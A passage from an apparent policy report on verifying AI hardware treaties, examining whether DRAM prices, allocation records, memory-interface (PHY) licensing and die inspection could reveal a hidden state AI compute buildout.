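Makers sell most DRAM at contract prices, which they negotiate with large customers for a set quantity and period. According to its *FAQ*, DRAMeXchange, a price service run as a division of TrendForce, surveys buyers and sellers and publishes a price range, usually monthly for PC memory and quarterly for phone memory. The makers don't all settle at once. In the October 2025 round, SK Hynix closed its deals quickly, Samsung held out for larger increases and Micron prolonged its talks, as TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Oct. 2025* (2025) describes.

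DRAMeXchange, which updates spot prices three times a day, estimates that only 5% to 10% of output reaches the spot market. Spot prices are normally above contract prices in a shortage and below them in a glut. In November 2026, a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $28 under contract and about $43 on the spot market, according to HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환* and GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання*, respectively.

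Large customers' contracts used to fix memory prices for six to twelve months, with quarterly adjustments of no more than about 10%. As prices climbed, makers moved to shorter contracts, some with "post-settlement" pricing, in which the customer pays the difference at the end if market prices have risen (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts as pricing power shifts back*). By July 2026, several US cloud companies had secured multi-year agreements that limit price increases (TrendForce, *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases*, 2026).

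DRAMeXchange excludes special deals with strategic customers from its contract prices, so a large AI buyer with such a deal could pay a price that the published figures don't include.

### How makers ration scarce memory

In a shortage, memory suppliers decide who gets memory as well as what it costs. They agreed on 2026 quantities with PC companies and module makers and delivered them quarter by quarter, according to udn's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. Late in the second quarter, suppliers began telling customers roughly how much to expect in 2027. TrendForce reports that extra output that spring went first to large modules for AI servers. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, cited by Tom's Hardware, found that many phone brands could not get enough memory even when they offered to pay more.

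Prices are a weaker signal when memory makers ration supply. If a maker supplied a secret buyer by delivering less to phone companies without changing the price, published prices would stay the same, and the shift would appear only in the maker's delivery plans.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The shortage began when cloud companies moved from training AI models to running them for large numbers of users. They needed ordinary servers as well as AI servers, so they bought DDR5 modules of every size, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). Memory makers used their newest processes and additional capacity for server memory and HBM, which left less for other types of memory.

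The table gives TrendForce's figures for all DRAM except HBM, alongside revenue for the whole industry. The first-quarter figures come from Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). Prices from the second quarter of 2026 onward are forecasts.

| Quarter | Rise in contract prices | Industry revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 45–50% | $54 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 93–98% | $97 billion |
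| Second quarter of 2026 | 58–63% | $155 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% | $193 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% | – |

Multiplying the midpoints gives a price about six times that of the third quarter of 2025. Individual chip prices rose by a similar factor. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*.

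Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. Samsung made a record operating profit of roughly $80 billion in the third quarter, while its phone and network division lost money. By January 2026, DRAM had risen from at most 3% of a television's component costs to 6% or 7%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026).

DRAM price growth slowed in late 2026. The DDR4 contract price rose 1.8% in November, and its spot price fell about 7% in three weeks. DDR5 spot prices were still rising slightly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027 and no more than 5% a quarter in the second half. Less than two weeks earlier, TrendForce had said price increases would gain momentum in the first quarter.

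Outsiders disagree on whether supply is growing. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects shipments to grow. Han's sources may be describing deliveries to their own part of the market.

### What a hidden buildout would do to prices

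The secret programme considered in the section on factory output has 100,000 accelerators and needs 12.8 million GB of DRAM. The industry produced about 13.1 billion GB in the third quarter of 2026, so buying the programme's memory in one quarter would take about 0.1% of output.

Ordinary swings in supply are much larger than what the programme needs. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Micron's shipments fell by about 4%. If Micron makes a fifth of the world's memory, that was about 100 million GB, or eight times the programme's needs. Industry shipments grew by about 4% in the third quarter of 2026, which added about 500 million GB. Stocks also change a lot. In January 2026, Samsung reportedly held six weeks of supply instead of the usual ten to twelve. A single day of Samsung's output would be enough for about four such programmes.

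The effect on prices depends on how readily other buyers cut back. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Factories running at full capacity can't produce more for several months, so other buyers have to give up whatever the secret buyer takes:

price rise (%) ≈ share of output taken (%) / elasticity

Figures from an earlier shortage allow a rough estimate of how much DRAM purchases fall when the price rises. I-Connect007's *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* reports that the price per gigabit rose 47% in the year to January 2018, while growth in the amount of memory sold averaged 13% from May 2017. The makers were aiming for about 20%. If buyers would have taken 20% more at the old price, the price rise cut their purchases by about 6%, an elasticity of 6 / 47 ≈ 0.1. If they would have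 taken 40% more, as they did in 2016, the elasticity was about 0.4.

| Accelerators supplied in one quarter | Memory (million GB) | Share of output | Price rise at elasticity 0.4 | Price rise at elasticity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12.8 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1 million | 128 | 1% | 2.4% | 10% |
| 3 million | 384 | 2.9% | 7% | 29% |
| 10 million | 1,280 | 9.8% | 24% | 98% |

If price ceilings cover half the market, prices in the other half would rise about twice as much as the table shows, because customers who pay a capped price have no reason to buy less. Rationing would reduce the price rise, since makers could cut other customers' deliveries without raising prices.

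### How large it would have to be

To recognise an unexplained price rise, analysts must know what the price would otherwise have been. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts are usually ranges five percentage points wide. Even if these forecasts were always right, a hidden purchase would have to raise prices by about 5% to stand out clearly. At the elasticities above, a purchase that large would be enough memory for 500,000 to 2 million accelerators in one quarter.

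The forecasts have been far less accurate than that. TrendForce first expected contract prices to rise 8% to 13% in the fourth quarter of 2025, then raised its forecast to 18% to 23%, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). The actual rise was 45% to 50%. For the following quarter, it first forecast a rise of 55% to 60%, according to TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026), but prices nearly doubled. Using the midpoints of these ranges, prices ended the fourth quarter 33% above the first forecast and the next quarter 24% above it.

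A hidden purchase that raised prices by 25% could have been mistaken for another forecasting error. A state could have bought enough memory for between 2.6 and 10 million accelerators in a quarter without raising prices by more than that. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so price monitoring would have missed a programme equal to 13% to 50% of the existing stock.

Prices were also volatile before the shortage. Micron's average DRAM price fell by almost half in its 2023 financial year and rose by more than 40% in 2025, according to Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026).

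OpenAI's deals for up to 900,000 wafers a month, about double the world's HBM production at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), show the scale at which a buildout becomes obvious. But outsiders learned of the deals from the companies' announcements and did not have to infer them from prices.

### Smaller markets and patient buyers

A purchase would be easier to notice in a smaller market. If the programme bought all its memory on the spot market in one quarter, it would take 1% to 2% of the memory traded there and could raise prices by 2% to 20%. A rise near 20% would attract attention, although a well-connected buyer could buy under contract instead.

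The GDDR7 market is also much smaller. Graphics cards worldwide use roughly 120 million GB a quarter, and the programme would need about a tenth of that. If GDDR responds like DRAM as a whole, its price might rise by 25% or more until makers moved wafers from other products.

GDDR prices can rise without an increase in GDDR purchases. In early 2026, demand for graphics memory weakened, but its price kept rising because it competes with DDR5 for production capacity, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). By the end of the year, demand for GDDR7 came mainly from AI chips that companies were buying openly. Another price increase could therefore have several ordinary explanations.

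A buyer could avoid even these signals by spreading purchases over two years. The programme would then buy 1.6 million GB a quarter, which would raise DRAM prices by about 0.1% at most and demand for graphics memory by slightly more than 1%.

A state with its own supplier would not need to buy on the market. In China, CXMT could deliver the memory at whatever price the government chose. If CXMT then supplied less to Chinese phone companies, they would have to buy more elsewhere, and world demand would rise by the same tiny amount as before. But if the memory came from new production lines, no existing customer would lose any. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add 85,000 wafers a month during 2026, and the programme would need fewer than 800 a month for a year.

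CXMT's published accounts would not help much either. According to TrendForce, the company recently earned more from server memory than from phone memory for the first time. Legitimate demand from Chinese data centers can explain that shift, but that demand could also hide the diversion of memory to a secret data center.

### What outsiders could infer in the past

Spot and contract prices have moved in opposite directions. In July 2019, just after Japan restricted exports of some chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, DRAM spot prices rose by an average of 24%. I-Connect007 reports that contract prices for a common DDR4 module fell by 10.5% in the same month because makers had large stocks and demand was weak. The rise in spot prices did not reflect a large new buyer.

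The cryptocurrency boom of 2017 is a closer comparison, because miners bought large numbers of gaming cards, which contain graphics memory. DRAM prices in general also rose steeply that year, so a rise in graphics memory prices was poor evidence of how much miners were buying. Nvidia's reported gaming sales grew too, but its accounts did not separate sales to miners from sales to gamers. In 2022 the company paid $5.5 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had failed to tell investors how much mining contributed to that growth, without admitting or denying them.

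Outsiders could also estimate how many cards were mining Ethereum from the network's total computing speed, which was public, but there would be no such figure for a secret AI programme.

Chinese companies' HBM purchases in 2024 are the best-known case of stockpiling memory for AI. The 7 million stacks they reportedly bought in the last month before US controls took effect were probably worth more than $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers. That was about 4% of quarterly DRAM revenue at the time. DRAMeXchange's price lists do not include HBM, and published estimates of the stockpile rely on analysts' research into shipments and customers.

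### Allocation records

Even economists who only want to know the price of DRAM have found published figures inadequate. Kenneth Flamm examined Dataquest's estimates, then the most commonly used source, and chose to build his own price series from data on individual transactions. Private transaction records have an even greater advantage over published figures for verification, because they identify the buyer.

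The shortage has led makers to collect more of this information. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have asked customers to name their own customers and state how much each is ordering, to prevent hoarding. Each company is making its own checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding*.

The secret programme's 12.8 million GB would barely affect the world price, but it equals the memory in 1.5 million phones. If an unfamiliar company ordered that amount and said it was for phones, inspectors could ask to see the phone, the assembly contract and the sales records. They could also compare a known brand's memory deliveries with the number of phones it shipped.

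A large company could still hide the purchase in its normal orders. Citrini Research expects Samsung's phones to use 2.7 billion GB in 2027, and the programme would need less than 0.5% of that. The records also depend on what customers tell the makers, and a customer who lies may risk only the loss of its supply. Buyers can also get some memory without going through the makers. TrendForce reports that during the shortage, some device manufacturers bought old stock from other companies' warehouses and removed the memory chips for reuse.

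### The January 2026 supply certification

The United States already requires exporters of some AI chips to provide information about supply. Under the January 2026 rule for accelerators such as Nvidia's H200, a company seeking the more lenient licence review for sales to China must certify that those sales will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that the sales will not divert capacity from US orders at foundries, the factories that make processors for other companies.

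The exporter must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security how many units it has shipped to US customers. For each product, the computing capacity it sells to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped in the United States. The agency can check these statements by any method it considers appropriate.

The exporter must also state each chip's memory bandwidth and the capacity of any memory packaged with it, but the rule does not require information about memory supply. Even so, a shortage of HBM could delay US orders just as a shortage of foundry capacity could. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, made this argument in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, according to The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says*. He wrote that HBM3E in chips bound for China could otherwise go to American customers. Nvidia replied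 that it could fill all approved H200 orders without affecting its other customers.

Public prices can't settle this disagreement. The agency would have to know how much HBM the makers had promised Nvidia, for which products and by when. That information is in allocation records, which the rule does not explicitly require.

The rule protects US buyers and was not designed to find hidden data centers, but it shows that a government can make permission to sell conditional on shipment data. This works for accelerators because there are few exporters, and the agency expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. A similar certificate for every sale of ordinary DRAM would involve thousands of buyers.

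### Access for a treaty body

A treaty body would need each maker to report the buyer, the stated end customer, the part number, the quantity and the delivery date. It would also need the quantities makers have promised for the coming year, so inspectors would have time to question an unusual order before delivery. Each government would have to require these reports by law and punish false statements. It would also have to make end-customer checks permanent, since makers have less reason to do them once memory is plentiful.

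The body would not need prices, and leaving them out would remove one of the memory makers' main objections. Cloud companies would still object, because the amount of memory they have reserved for 2027 indicates how many servers they plan to install. Phone brands would not want to reveal how many units of an unreleased model they expect to sell. Governments would probably try to exclude purchases by their armed forces and intelligence agencies, which would exempt some of the most likely owners of a secret cluster. China would also worry that the United States could use a list of CXMT's customers to choose companies for new export restrictions.

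The treaty body could limit disclosure by giving each buyer a code and revealing the buyer's identity only when an order needed explaining. Each buyer would need the same code at every maker so that the body could add up orders split between Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and CXMT. Each part of a split order can look ordinary to the maker that receives it, and competition law discourages the makers from comparing their lists.

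## Memory controller and PHY designs as an alternative control point

Memory is hard to trace once it is mixed in with billions of identical parts. A treaty could instead track the circuits that connect memory to a processor. Designing fast versions of these circuits takes specialised engineers, and many chip companies license them from a few suppliers.

### What the controller and PHY do

A DRAM chip only responds to commands, which come from the memory controller on the processor. The controller puts the processor's requests in order, opens the right rows of cells and makes sure every row is refreshed in time. The PHY (short for physical layer) turns these commands and data into electrical signals, and turns the signals that come back into bits.

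Each memory type has its own commands, voltages and timing, so a processor with only a DDR5 interface cannot use GDDR7. The interface has to be on the processor die or on another die in the same package, and nobody can add it after the chip is made.

The memory controller is ordinary digital logic. *GDDR Memory for High-Performance AI Inference* (Ferro and Kamath, 2025) describes one that runs at only 1.25 GHz, while each GDDR7 pin carries 40 Gb/s. The controller keeps up by handling 256 bits per clock cycle on each channel, which gives 1.25 × 256 / 8 = 40 GB/s. A GDDR7 package has four channels, for a total of 160 GB/s.

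Suppliers deliver the controller as code, which the customer's software can turn into a layout for any factory, but they deliver the PHY, which is largely analog, as a finished layout for one factory process.

### Why a fast PHY is hard to design

At 16 Gb/s, the PHY has at most 62.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to send or capture each bit, according to Micron. A signal travels about 9 millimetres along a circuit board in that time, so a small difference in length between two wires is enough to put their bits out of step.

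The processor corrects for these differences by training the link. It sends known patterns, counts the errors and adjusts the timing of each wire until the data arrive reliably. GDDR7 chips have built-in pattern generators and error counters for this purpose, according to JEDEC.

Training matters more for GDDR7 than for many other fast connections. PCIe and Ethernet send data continuously, so the receiver can work out the timing from the data. GDDR7 sends data in bursts too short for the receiver to do this, according to a talk published by Conference Concepts (2024). The same wires also carry data in both directions, so the processor has to train reading and writing separately.

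GDDR7 also uses three voltage levels instead of the usual two. Two consecutive signals then have 3² = 9 possible combinations, enough to encode three bits (2³ = 8 values) instead of two. At 32 Gb/s, each signal can therefore last about 47 picoseconds instead of 31. But the voltage difference between adjacent levels is halved, so noise causes errors more easily.

LPDDR5X uses two signal levels and runs at lower speeds. At 10.667 Gb/s, each bit lasts about 94 picoseconds. Design & Reuse's *Beyond Limits* attributes the difficulty to the low signal voltage of 0.5 volts, which requires a very steady power supply. The PHY also has to cancel interference from earlier bits.

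The PHY's analog circuits depend on exactly how a factory's transistors behave, so engineers have to redo much of the PHY for each process. Cadence, a US supplier, lists its GDDR7 PHY separately for three related TSMC processes (N5P, N4P and N3P) and for Samsung's factories. Design & Reuse's *GDDR7 Memory PHY for TSMC N5P* is one of these listings.

### Who supplies the designs

Large chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD mostly design their own interfaces, so those designs never reach the licensing market. Many smaller companies license interfaces from outside suppliers. The table lists the fastest designs that five suppliers have announced.

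| Supplier | Home | GDDR | LPDDR | Processes announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | United States | GDDR7, 36 Gb/s | LPDDR6, 14.4 Gb/s; LPDDR5X, 10.7 Gb/s | TSMC 5 nm to 3 nm and Samsung for GDDR7 |
| Synopsys | United States | none listed | LPDDR6, 14.4 Gb/s; LPDDR5X, 10.67 Gb/s | TSMC 3 nm and 2 nm for its newest LPDDR design |
| Rambus | United States | GDDR7 controller only, 40 Gb/s | controllers only | any, since controllers are code |
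| Innosilicon | China | GDDR7, 32 Gb/s | LPDDR6, 14.4 Gb/s | 55 nm to 3 nm across its products |
| OPENEDGES | South Korea | GDDR6 | LPDDR6; LPDDR5X, 8.5 Gb/s | 12 nm to 4 nm for LPDDR5X |

Rambus used to sell PHYs too. Cadence (2023) announced that it would buy that business, including its engineers, while Rambus kept the controllers. A customer for Rambus's *GDDR7 Controller* now needs a PHY from another company. Synopsys (2026) lists designs for LPDDR, DDR and HBM but none for GDDR. OPENEDGES (2026) lists GDDR6 but not GDDR7.

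That leaves Cadence and Innosilicon as the only suppliers in the table with a GDDR7 PHY. *Driving Innovation* (Ferro, 2024) called Cadence's PHY the first to work in silicon. Innosilicon (2026) claims to be the only licensing company whose GDDR7 design has gone into mass production, but does not name the products.

The LPDDR6 speeds may also exceed what anyone has tested with real memory. *Delivering LPDDR6 Read/Write Eyes at 10.67 Gb/s* (Murdock, 2026) reports that the first LPDDR6 samples ran at no more than 10.67 Gb/s. This matters little for verification, since LPDDR5X at that speed is already fast enough for an accelerator.

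### How a control could work

A PHY supplier learns a lot about its customer's chip. According to Ferro and Kamath, Cadence helps customers plan where the interfaces go on the die, checks the wiring of the package and circuit board, and helps test the first chips. Cadence therefore knows how many memory interfaces the chip will have, often a year or more before production begins.

A treaty could require suppliers to report each new licence, including the customer, the manufacturing process and the number of interfaces. Licence conditions could forbid customers from passing the design on or using it in another chip. Companies that design their own interfaces would have to report new chips themselves, which would be harder to check.

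Chip factories could confirm these reports, because they need a chip's complete layout to make its masks. US rules already let factories attest to a chip's transistor count, and a treaty could have them attest to its number of memory interfaces too. Some suppliers put text tags in their layouts so that factories can report which licensed designs a chip contains. A dishonest designer could delete the tags, but software could still search the layout for the shape of a known PHY.

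A government could also restrict the software that engineers use to design chips. Synopsys, Cadence and the German company Siemens dominate this market. Customers need software keys to run the programs, and the keys expire. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) made clear that a key falls under the same export controls as the software it unlocks. If the government imposes a licence requirement after the original sale, renewal keys need a licence, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

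A PHY layout is a file that needs no key, so a customer that has received it can keep using it even if the supplier withdraws support.

### The design-software restrictions of 2025

The United States briefly tried a broad version of the software control in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Siemens a letter on 23 May that restricted sales of design software and related technology to customers in China. Synopsys (2025) announced that it had received a letter on 29 May about new China restrictions, and suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year.

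BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, 40 days after the first letter, as part of a trade deal that also covered Chinese exports of rare earths. Synopsys began restoring access that day (Synopsys, 2025). According to Hemmelgarn (2025), Siemens had restored full access and resumed sales and support in China by 3 July.

The restrictions were too short to test how well China could design chips without the software. If keys last three years and expire at an even rate, only about 3% of Synopsys' Chinese customers would have needed a renewal during its 34 days of restrictions. The others could have continued working, though without support or new products.

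In September 2025, Synopsys told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new chip designs in China and that its business of licensing designs such as PHYs had fallen short of expectations. Customers may hesitate to start a two-year project if they could lose a supplier halfway through. That makes the control somewhat effective, but it also gives Chinese companies a reason to choose Chinese suppliers.

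Design software is also a very blunt way to control memory interfaces, because engineers use the same programs to design chips for phones, cars and washing machines. Cutting off a country's access would affect nearly every chip designer there. Another weakness for verification, as the trade deal suggests, is that a government may give up such a control in return for something unrelated to AI.

Buyers can evade checks on design tools, too. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay more than $140 million for selling design tools to a Chinese military university. The university, which was already subject to export restrictions, had bought the tools under another name.

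### GDDR7

The main argument for controlling interface designs is that it affects companies that design processors and leaves phone and PC makers free to buy memory. This argument is strongest for GDDR7, because few kinds of processor use it. A report that an unfamiliar company had licensed sixteen GDDR7 interfaces for one chip would be worth investigating.

Old designs are also less dangerous because a PHY is tied to its manufacturing process. A company that kept a GDDR7 layout for TSMC's N5P process could not use it at a Chinese factory without redoing much of the work. To use the layout as it is, the company would have to return to TSMC, where inspectors could check it.

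But a Chinese accelerator designer could get a GDDR7 PHY from Innosilicon, which already offers one. In 2020 Innosilicon announced that it had completed a test chip on an advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, so it has experience with domestic production. Foreign suppliers could not stop it from adapting its GDDR7 PHY to such a process. The designer would still have to get the GDDR7 memory from abroad, because China has no known maker of it.

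GDDR6 is also an easy substitute. At its top speed of 24 Gb/s, a GDDR6 package delivers 96 GB/s. Matching the bandwidth of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 would take fifteen of these packages, or thirteen GDDR7 packages at 28 Gb/s. More suppliers offer designs for GDDR6 than for GDDR7, and Innosilicon (2025) has delivered one for a 28-nanometre process, which Chinese factories can easily run.

The control would also miss finished Nvidia cards, which already contain the interface and have so far been Chinese companies' main source of GDDR accelerators. Reporting GDDR7 licences would therefore be easy and occasionally useful, but refusing them would do little to limit China's supply of AI hardware.

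### LPDDR5X

For LPDDR5X, even reporting every licence would be of little use. Companies make more than a billion phones a year, each with an LPDDR interface in its processor. Synopsys offers the same LPDDR PHY for phones, cars, AI chips and data centers, including servers with SOCAMM modules. A phone-chip company could legally license the design and reuse it in an accelerator with many more copies of the interface.

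China can also make fast LPDDR interfaces domestically. Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone has a processor made by SMIC that uses LPDDR5, the generation before LPDDR5X. LPDDR5 runs at up to 6.4 Gb/s per pin. If China could not move beyond LPDDR5, an accelerator would need 28 packages with 64 data pins each to match the RTX Pro 5500's memory bandwidth, instead of 17 with LPDDR5X at its top speed. That would make the accelerator larger and more expensive but would not prevent a state from building it.

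A more selective rule would cover only chips with an unusually wide LPDDR interface. A phone processor typically has 64 data pins for memory. A threshold of 256 pins, or eight 32-pin interfaces, would exempt phones and most laptops. But a customer could place more copies of the licensed layout on the die than it declared, so someone would have to examine the finished chip.

### Counting interfaces on a die

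PHYs usually sit along the edges of a processor die, close to the contacts that lead to the memory. A chip with several memory interfaces has several copies of the same PHY block, which an experienced analyst can recognise in an image of the die. The chip's maximum memory bandwidth is the number of interfaces times the maximum bandwidth of each.

Ferro and Kamath compare designs for a chip that needs about 500 GB/s. Four GDDR7 interfaces at 32 Gb/s per pin provide 4 × 32 × 32 / 8 = 512 GB/s. Twelve LPDDR5X interfaces at 9.6 Gb/s per pin provide only 461 GB/s and take up more of the die and circuit board. At the same speeds, matching an H100's memory bandwidth would take about 27 GDDR7 interfaces or 88 LPDDR5X interfaces. An accelerator without HBM therefore needs a conspicuous number of interfaces, although a designer may spread them over several dies.

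The next table shows how many 32-data-pin interfaces current chips have. The figure for Crescent Island is an estimate based on the chip's bandwidth.

| Chip or card | Memory | Interfaces | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical phone processor | LPDDR5X | 2 | 85 |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 gaming card | GDDR7 | 4 | 448 |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 gaming card | GDDR7 | 8 | 960 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | GDDR7 | 16 | 1,792 |
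| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | GDDR7 | 16 | 1,792 |
| Apple M3 Ultra | LPDDR5 | 32 | 819 |
| Nvidia Vera CPU | LPDDR5X | 32 | 1,200 |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | about 40 | 1,500 |

The count clearly separates phone processors from accelerators, but not accelerators from other powerful chips such as Vera, which is a CPU, and the M3 Ultra, which goes into desktop computers. For GDDR7, the RTX 5090 and the RTX Pro 6000 use the same die, so inspectors could not tell the gaming card from the AI card even with a perfect image of it. They would also have to measure how much of the die is arithmetic units, and then ask what the owner uses the chip for.

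Commercial laboratories already study chip layouts. TechInsights' *Micron Y52Q D1β 16 Gb LPDDR5X Memory Floorplan Analysis* (2026) identifies the functional blocks of a memory die from optical, X-ray and electron-microscope images. Analysts can examine processors in a similar way. Opening a chip usually destroys it, but one or two samples of each design are enough because chips made with the same masks have the same layout.

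Inspectors can learn most of what they need about a finished server by counting the memory packages on the board. A die image helps where that count is misleading. An RTX Pro 6000 has 32 packages, but each pair shares one interface, so inspectors using the package count alone would estimate twice its real bandwidth. Conversely, Nvidia's H100 die has interfaces for six HBM stacks, while the standard product uses five. If the maker had disabled part of a chip only in software, the die image would show how much bandwidth the owner could get by re-enabling it.

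Counting interfaces is most useful before a processor has any memory attached. If inspectors at a chip factory find an undeclared design with 40 LPDDR interfaces and a large area of arithmetic units, they can question it months before anyone orders the memory. They would need to examine every die meant for the same package. AMD's MI300 accelerators, for example, have their memory interfaces on separate dies beneath the ones that do the arithmetic, so an inspector who saw only the upper dies would miss them.
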